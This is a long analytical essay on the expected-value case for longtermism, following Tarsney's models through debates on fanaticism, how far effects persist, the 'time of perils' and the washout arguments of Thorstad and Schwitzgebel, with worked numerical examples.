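If the payoff is large enough, expected value can favour an option that almost certainly achieves nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023, later published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Tarsney defines it roughly as the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some greater good such that a rational person must prefer that probability of the greater good to the certainty of the lesser one.

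The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims magical powers and promises a vast reward in return for a little money. However implausible the claim, the stranger can name a reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Friedman and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts expectational utilitarianism without limit should be far more concerned with offers like this than with Tarsney's inputs, such as the speed of settlement and the value of r. Tarsney excludes exotic possibilities such as computers that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and he notes that including them would raise the expected value of L but make the worry about fanaticism worse. His calculation therefore relies on small probabilities down to some level that he doesn't specify.

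Friedman and colleagues say that level is already lower than many longtermists would accept. They quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that longtermists are really asking for 30 million dollars to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely. His figures work out to a p of about $3\times10^{-8}$ per million dollars, over a million times Tarsney's estimate.

The same reasoning could apply to uncertainty about ethics. Far more is at stake in the distant future under total utilitarianism than under most other moral theories. If people should also maximise expected value across the moral theories they are unsure about, a small credence in total utilitarianism might be enough to justify longtermism. Tarsney mentions this possibility and notes that philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way. The disagreement also affects the Dyson Spheres scenario, because it isn't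 clear whether doubts about the moral status of simulated minds are doubts about facts or about values.

### Measuring dependence on tiny probabilities

To measure how far a choice depends on extreme possibilities, Tarsney proposes removing each option's worst outcomes, up to a total probability of μ, and its best outcomes, up to the same total, then recalculating the expected values. The smallest μ that changes which option is best is $\mu^*$, and the choice scores $1-2\mu^*$. A score near 1 means that ignoring very unlikely outcomes would reverse the decision. Tarsney intends this only as a rough guide, since two nearly equal options also score close to 1.

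Tarsney suggests that, on a pessimistic view, L's advantage might depend on a series of unlikely assumptions with a joint probability of $10^{-18}$ or less. On an optimistic view, p is about $10^{-7}$, and settlement, high speed, a very low r and astronomical value per star are each more likely than not. N would then come out ahead only if a funder ignored a probability of perhaps $10^{-8}$ or more. Tarsney warns against taking either figure literally.

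Both figures include p, the small chance that the grant makes the difference between survival and extinction. Whether trimming removes p depends on what counts as a payoff. Suppose humanity has a 0.5 chance of surviving under N and a $0.5+p$ chance under L. Survival is worth X, extinction is worth nothing, and N adds 1 V either way. If the payoffs are total outcomes, then after trimming (for μ below $0.5-p$) the difference in expected value is

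$$EV(L)-EV(N)=\frac{pX}{1-2\mu}-1.$$

If L was better before trimming ($pX>1$), it stays better however much the funder trims. Survival and extinction each have a probability of about one half, so neither is rare enough to trim, and p remains as the difference between two large probabilities. The choice scores close to 0, even if p is $2\times10^{-14}$.

Suppose now that the payoffs are the difference the grant makes. L yields X with probability p and nothing otherwise. Trimming a probability of p from the top removes every case in which L succeeds, so N comes out better, and the same choice now scores almost exactly 1.

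In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that ignoring the tails doesn't restrain someone who can cut the risk of extinction from 0.5 to slightly less. He also argues that people should care about how well things turn out, not about the difference they make. He doesn't apply this to his earlier trimming test, but if he is right, p should drop out of both illustrations, while the unlikely assumptions would remain. With Tarsney's minimum credences, trimming a little under one in a million from the top removes the stable spacefaring futures that make L worth 47.4 V. On the optimistic view, where each assumption is more likely than not, the funder would have to trim several percent to remove them, and few people would call it fanatical to rely on a chance that large.

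The size of p also depends on the size of the grant. If returns are constant, a grant of 100 billion dollars would multiply p by 100,000, to $2\times10^{-9}$, and would multiply the value of N by the same factor. The comparison between L and N would not change, but the larger donor would be relying on a much less extreme probability.

### Accepting or avoiding fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly with a step-by-step argument. Exchanging a guaranteed good for a slightly lower chance of a much greater good seems to be an improvement. Similar exchanges can be repeated until the chance is minuscule and the good is astronomical. If every exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original guaranteed good. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that at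 least one exchange is not an improvement or that "better than" is not transitive.

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), recommends ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. The idea dates back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Simple versions of it depend too much on how a person describes the possibilities, since she can divide a likely outcome into many unlikely ones by describing it in enough detail. Small risks also add up, so someone who ignores each of them may make disaster nearly inevitable in the long run.

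It is also doubtful that the policy favours N. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people who treat tiny probabilities as zero should still be longtermists. The example above shows one way this can be true, since neither survival nor extinction is improbable enough for such a person to ignore.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different reason for setting small probabilities to zero. Evidence is often too coarse to support any definite probability for a very unlikely outcome. This seems a fair challenge to Tarsney's p, since no observation could distinguish $2\times10^{-14}$ from zero. The objection is much weaker for a large, well-funded programme, because its effect on the risk might be big enough to estimate.

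Tarsney's own argument against anti-fanaticism concerns people who always prefer a certain improvement to a small enough shift in probability. Imagine a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results, each of which gives someone 1,001 extra years of happy life. An anti-fanatic who disregards chances of 1 in 1,000 will give up the 1,001 years in one result to add a year to every result. She then makes the same trade for each of the other results. After all 1,000 trades, every result gives 1,000 years, which is worse than the original 1,001. To avoid cyclic preferences, she must refuse a trade at some point.

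Tarsney favours a middle position on which rationality sometimes requires neither preference, so not everyone must be a fanatic. This leaves open when the requirement to maximise expected value stops applying, a question he had addressed in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney proposes that a rational person must reject dominated options but may otherwise choose as she likes.

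Taken by themselves, neither L nor N dominates the other. N is certain to produce 1 V, while only L can produce X. But the total value of the world also depends on much that the grant doesn't affect, such as whether there are happy or miserable beings on other planets. Call this background value B, and assume that it is independent of the grant. For any level of total value t, L's chance of reaching t minus N's chance is

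$$p\,\Pr(t-X\le B<t)\;-\;\Pr(t-1\le B<t).$$

The first term covers cases where L succeeds and lifts the total to t. The second covers cases where N's single valon is just enough to reach t. If the funder is so unsure about B that she spreads her probability for it almost evenly over intervals longer than X, the whole expression is positive whenever $pX>1$. L then dominates N, and she must choose L.

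For smaller p, this takes more uncertainty. The first term can't exceed p, so L dominates only if no one-valon range of B has a probability above p. With p at $2\times10^{-14}$, the funder's uncertainty has to cover at least $5\times10^{13}$ V, which is what humanity would produce on Earth in 83 million years at today's level. Such wide uncertainty is more plausible than it sounds, because estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise vary enormously. Oddly, though, a funder's duties then depend on how unsure she is about life in other galaxies. Tarsney accepts and defends this consequence.

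In the *Synthese* paper, Tarsney calls the choice between L and N borderline on this view. He thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough to require L when L has the higher expected value, but other reasonable estimates would make L optional.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum have disagreed about whether the case for longtermism depends on fanaticism. One argued that it does, because Tarsney's point estimates leave the matter unsettled and L wins clearly only after he includes unlikely futures with enormous payoffs. Another replied that averaging over possibilities is not fanatical, and compared it to how people apply for jobs they probably won't get because the job would be worth the effort. This reader added that someone who thinks settlement and a low r are reasonably likely does not need to rely on tiny probabilities.

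The second reader is right about those assumptions. If a funder gives settlement a 10% chance, and gives r a 10% chance of being $10^{-5}$ or lower if settlement happens, L is worth about 330 V. That figure doesn't depend on Dyson spheres, but it still relies on a p of $2\times10^{-14}$. Whether relying on such a small probability makes her a fanatic depends on whether she should judge the grant by the difference it makes or by how likely each future is once she has made it.

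## Whether the model captures how effects last or fade

Both models start in 3022, and from then on the grant's effect faces the same yearly chance, r, of an exogenous nullifying event (ENE). Tarsney chooses that date because he takes the far future to begin where people no longer have detailed information about particular events and can predict general trends at most. Friedman and colleagues object that he assumes what a sceptic disputes, which is that the effect will last until then. In their dialogue, a sceptic named Sandy is surprised that the effect has to last 1,000 years before Tarsney starts to discount it. Friedman and colleagues suspect that forecasters do no better than chance on complex events more than about ten years ahead. The nuclear forecasts from 1988 and 1997 did better than chance over 25 years, but that is far short of 1,000.

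Tarsney defines p as the rise in the probability that a civilisation exists in 3022, so p already allows for anything that undoes the grant's effect before then. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by q. It makes a difference in 3022 only if humanity then survives nine more centuries. If the risk is 19% per century, the chance of that is $0.81^9$, or 15%, and p is 0.15q. At Rees's 50% per century, p is q/512. Someone who accepted Rees's figure and wrongly thought Tarsney had left out these losses would divide his p by 512. That would lower the cubic threshold for r by a factor of about 4.8, to $2.8\times10^{-5}$.

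The size of p is harder to defend. Tarsney gets it by imagining that everyone works on survival for 1,000 years, and Sandy points out that people working in year 500 would only have to look 500 years ahead. An effort that people keep renewing for 1,000 years is weak evidence about the effects of a single grant made today. Tarsney accepts that someone could argue for a smaller p, either because the world is too chaotic to predict a grant's effects even decades ahead, or because humanity is already locked into a course nobody can change.

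Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, discounts the future much more steeply. Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also brings forward engineered pandemics. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world leaves its current "epistemic regime", in which past trends are a useful guide to a policy's effects. This figure combines 1.6% for transformative artificial intelligence, 0.3% for a major economic break and 0.08% for extinction from other causes. At 2% a year, the chance that past trends still apply is one half after 34 years and about 1 in 600 million after 1,000. Clancy also derived rates of 0.05% to 0.7% from a forecasting tournament but thought them probably too low.

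Setting r to Clancy's 2% would make L worth less than a millionth of N, but Clancy's rate isn't an estimate of r. It applies to policies that make no expected difference once the regime ends, and Clancy models extinction separately because preventing it doesn't meet that condition. A grant that prevents extinction in 2040 would still make a difference in 2140, even if nobody today can predict anything else about that year.

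### Effects that wear off

An effect can also end without any event that cancels it. Friedman and colleagues imagine a donor who pays to teach a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises. The leaders retire, and their successors never learn the lessons. If a fixed share f of an effect disappears each year, its expected size after t years is proportional to

$$e^{-ft}\,e^{-rt}=e^{-(r+f)t},$$

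so the models can include steady fading if f is added to r. Lessons that lose half their force every 20 years have an f of about 0.035, which would leave almost nothing for the far future.

For a grant against extinction, however, this kind of fading belongs in p. If the trained leaders prevent a war that would have killed everyone, humanity still exists after they retire. Adding f to r makes sense for things like better courts or kinder values, where the improvement itself has to last.

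Benefits and harms to a society often don't last. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *The scope of longtermism* (2021) that half a century after American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, the worst-hit areas did not differ significantly from the least-hit in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the African regions that slave traders raided most heavily, but there are only a few dozen such findings, and researchers dispute many of them.

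This is fairly good evidence against assuming that a reform will last. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since bombed cities recovered because people survived and came back.

### If the danger declines

Many people believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk of catastrophe will fall. Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he considers this belief speculative. He cites Thorstad's 2022 paper, *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, for the case against it.

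Tarsney also has doubts. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but those risks are arguably small compared with engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial superintelligence, and distance offers limited protection against these. The risks that worry people most today were also largely unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may create new dangers as old ones recede. If there is a time of perils, it could be mostly over by 3022.

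A rising r would be a more pessimistic assumption than a constant one, though. If danger has grown with technology for a century, it might keep growing. Suppose r starts at $10^{-5}$ and doubles every 10,000 years. In the cubic growth model, L would then be worth about 14 V, compared with 33,200 V if r stayed at $10^{-5}$. L would still be better than N, but by a much smaller margin.

Toby Ord hopes for the opposite, a lasting safety that he calls existential security. MichaelA suggests representing it as an r that falls towards zero. When the rate changes over time, the chance that no ENE has happened by time t is

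$$\exp\left(-\int_0^t r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the integral of r over time approaches a finite limit, the chance that no ENE ever happens is above zero, but its size depends heavily on how quickly r falls. If r starts at $10^{-3}$ and halves every 1,000 years, the integral approaches 1.44 and the chance is $e^{-1.44}$, or 24%. If r halves only every 10,000 years, the integral approaches 14.4 and the chance is about 1 in 1.8 million.

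A rate can also fall towards zero too slowly to leave any chance that an ENE never happens. If r is $1/(1000+t)$, it again starts at $10^{-3}$, but the chance that no ENE has happened by time t is $1000/(1000+t)$. This shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that cubic growth eventually outpaces it. Once settlers have filled the Milky Way, L's yearly contribution falls for about 40 million years, because stars are so sparse outside the galaxy, and then rises until the stars burn out.

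If r halves every 1,000 years, L would be worth about 1.4 V even in the steady state model, compared with only 0.000012 V if r stays at $10^{-3}$. But this assumes that all kinds of ENEs become rarer at the same rate. Security would make catastrophes rarer, but it wouldn't stop a new intelligent species from evolving on an Earth where humans had died out. If such positive ENEs continue at a rate of $10^{-7}$ a year, L's value drops to about 0.03 V in the steady state model but remains above 200 million V in the cubic growth model.

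Even this may exaggerate the effect of a replacement species. If every civilisation has to pass through its own time of perils, the newcomers would face dangers that humanity had already survived, so their arrival would remove only part of the difference between the two histories. This complication doesn't arise if r is constant, because a young civilisation is then exactly as safe as an old one.

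### Survival, institutions and lock-in

Tarsney concludes from his models that preventing existential catastrophe may be worth more than reforming institutions or changing social values. He reasons that reforms are easier to undo, or to achieve later, and so may have a much higher r. In the cubic growth model, raising r from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ cuts the value of L by a factor of about 100 million, from 33,200 V to 0.000344 V.

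As MichaelA notes, Tarsney must mean extinction here, because "existential catastrophe" usually also covers permanent tyranny. A reform can also prevent extinction. If a better treaty on biological weapons stops a pandemic that would have killed everyone, it makes no difference in the model whether the treaty is still in force 500 years later.

In the same forum discussion, a reader called jackmalde objected that Tarsney presents his claim about institutions as intuitive and hardly argues for it. The reader also pointed out that a locked-in system of government is persistent by definition, and cited Greaves and MacAskill on "attractor states", conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is one, and they suggest that a strong world government could be another. Governments have often fallen to foreign rivals, revolutions or coups. A world government would have no foreign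 rivals, surveillance could prevent revolutions, and police and armies run by artificial intelligence could leave nobody to carry out a coup.

MichaelA replied that he doubted how often apparent lock-in would be real. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) is also doubtful in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He thinks a very rigid system might increase the risk of extinction because it couldn't respond to unforeseen problems, and that creative and intelligent descendants are unlikely to stay bound to present values forever. His first point is a good reason to think that lock-in would end eventually, but a weaker reason to think it would end within a few thousand years. That difference matters a lot in Tarsney's model.

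Suppose a reform has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking in, with an r of $10^{-5}$, and otherwise has an r of $10^{-3}$. If it matched L in every other respect, it would be worth about 33 V, a thousandth of the value of preventing extinction at an r of $10^{-5}$. With no chance of locking in, the fraction would be about a hundred-millionth. The averaging over r that Tarsney uses to defend L therefore also strengthens the case for such reforms.

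A reform would also differ from L in other respects. One country's courts matter far less than the existence of a civilisation, but a million dollars may have a much better chance of changing them than the $2\times10^{-14}$ chance Tarsney allows it of securing civilisation's survival. His ranking may well be correct, but a higher r for institutions isn't enough to establish it.

### Whether what survives stays good

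A civilisation could last a very long time without remaining good. It might alternate between good and bad institutions, or wander between them unpredictably, so that the average value of its existence was close to zero. Preventing its extinction would then have a lasting effect but little expected value. Tarsney finds this worry more compelling than doubts about p. MichaelA adds that the bad periods would have to be worse than nothing, since wandering between very good and slightly good wouldn't average out to zero.

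Tarsney answers that the good and the bad would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be an improbable coincidence. How closely they must cancel depends on r. Suppose a bad year is as harmful as a good year is beneficial, and a share g of all years are good. L's value is then multiplied by $2g-1$. If r is $10^{-5}$, L still beats N unless g is below about 0.500015, so Tarsney's reply is strong. If r is $10^{-4}$, L beats N only if g is above 0.65. L would then lose to N if civilisation were good 60% of the time, which would not be an improbable coincidence.

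His reply also leaves open whether the average is positive. If g is below one half, saving the civilisation does harm in expectation, and the harm grows as r falls.

A near-perfect balance between possible good and bad long-term effects doesn't have to be a coincidence if it comes from ignorance. Thorstad describes a common view on which someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should think it as likely to be good as bad by any given amount. Weak evidence shouldn't move her far from that even balance. For example, the Roman destruction of Carthage had a major influence on the modern world, but even now it is very hard to say whether that influence was good.

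Thorstad uses this "washing out" to argue that longtermism holds in fewer decisions than its advocates suppose, but he makes an exception for some work against extinction. His example is the Space Guard Survey, in which American researchers spent 70 million dollars and mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Using a low estimate of $10^{13}$ future lives, he calculates a cost of 7 dollars per expected life. His inputs give about 42,000 dollars, because the lower figure omits the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact in a given century. The survey would beat vitamin A supplements, at 3,000 dollars per life, only if the expected number of future lives were above about $1.4\times10^{14}$. Many longtermist estimates are far higher, up to $10^{55}$.

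### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

Schwitzgebel goes further than Thorstad and argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action available today will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He recognises that a slight imbalance, such as 50.1% good to 49.9% bad, could be enough for a longtermist when trillions of lives are at stake. So he argues for complete ignorance, or "cluelessness", by telling stories in which apparent disasters turn out well.

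In one story, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to ruin the planet in the process. Let X be the yearly value of an Earth with humans and other thriving species. The Earth is worth X/100 a year if humans die out peacefully, and X/200 a year after the catastrophe. Over a billion years, peaceful extinction now yields $10^7X$, while carrying on yields about $5\times10^6X$, so peaceful extinction now would be better.

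This result depends on the billion-year time horizon. Over one million years, carrying on yields about 15,000X and peaceful extinction 10,000X. With Schwitzgebel's numbers, extinction is the better option only if the horizon is longer than about two million years.

In another story, humanity learns to be careful from a nuclear war. The war has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. But the lesson has to last about 5,000 years to offset the initial 5% risk, and the leaders Friedman and colleagues describe forgot theirs within a generation. Doubts about whether good effects persist therefore apply to this lesson too.

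Schwitzgebel offers these two stories, neither of which he believes, to show that such stories are easy to invent and hard to assess, and that nobody has good grounds for preferring the longtermist ones. The stories show that whether a very distant effect is good or bad can depend on arbitrary details. They give weaker support to the claim that every story is equally plausible, since both need rather special assumptions.

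He also argues that even if people can tell good actions from bad, the benefit would be negligible. If an effect has a 50% chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$. He then considers a 1% chance that humanity becomes very safe after 10,000 years, with only a 1% risk per million years from then on. Even at that rate, the chance of lasting a billion years is only 0.004%.

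A 50% risk per century corresponds to an r of about 0.007, at which L is worth almost nothing. A 1% risk per million years corresponds to an r of $10^{-8}$, at which L is worth $4.49\times10^{11}$ V in the cubic growth model. About 99% of that value arrives in the first billion years, so Schwitzgebel could be right about everything after that without much affecting the comparison between L and N. At an r of $10^{-5}$, his being right about that later period would not affect the comparison at all, because nearly all of L's value arrives within about a million years.

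Schwitzgebel thinks people should try to consider the next thousand years, but should stop somewhere between a thousand and a billion years out. He suggests ten thousand, a million or ten million years as possible cutoffs. If the cutoff is ten thousand years, he and Tarsney disagree at $r=10^{-5}$, since L takes about 17,000 years to match N. If the cutoff is a million years, they hardly disagree about this case.

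His remaining argument is that, over a future with no time limit, an action's total expected value is undefined if there is any chance that it has infinitely many good and bad effects. This is equally true of vitamin A supplements, so it gives no reason to prefer N. The problem comes from adding up value over an unlimited future, which Tarsney avoids by assuming that the universe eventually stops supporting life.

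An earlier blog post by Schwitzgebel, from January 2022, bears more directly on r. He argued, correctly, that humanity could not survive a risk of 1% per century for a million years. But that risk corresponds to an r of about $10^{-4}$, at which L is worth a little over 3 V in the cubic growth model. L can therefore be the better choice even if humanity has almost no chance of lasting a million years.

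Richard Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, replied that the risk might not stay so high, because humanity might spread across many star systems or a friendly artificial intelligence might prevent people from doing grave harm. He argued that any non-trivial chance of such safety would make the expected value of the future astronomical. In the comments, Schwitzgebel conceded that a credence of about 1% in long-term survival might be reasonable, though he later wondered whether to withdraw this. With a 1% credence in settlement and an r of $10^{-6}$, L would be worth at least 474,000 V.

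This is a good answer to the claim that effects cannot last, but it doesn't answer cluelessness. A small chance of a very low r makes the future more important, whether it is good or bad, so Chappell also needs a reason to expect it to be good. He argues that greater wealth, knowledge and ability to solve problems help humanity by default, and that anyone who expects them to do harm must give a special explanation. Schwitzgebel replied that an obvious explanation is that people in the 21st century are plausibly more able to destroy themselves than people in the 17th because they can do more. Chappell agreed that some technologies are dangerous but didn't think this made greater capacities harmful in general.

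Their disagreement matters more for grants that speed up growth or research than for L, which aims only to keep humanity in existence. A funder considering L doesn't have to decide whether more technology is good, but she needs to think that human survival over the next several thousand years, and perhaps the next million, is more likely to be good than bad. If r is anywhere near $10^{-4}$, she also needs to think the margin is wide enough.
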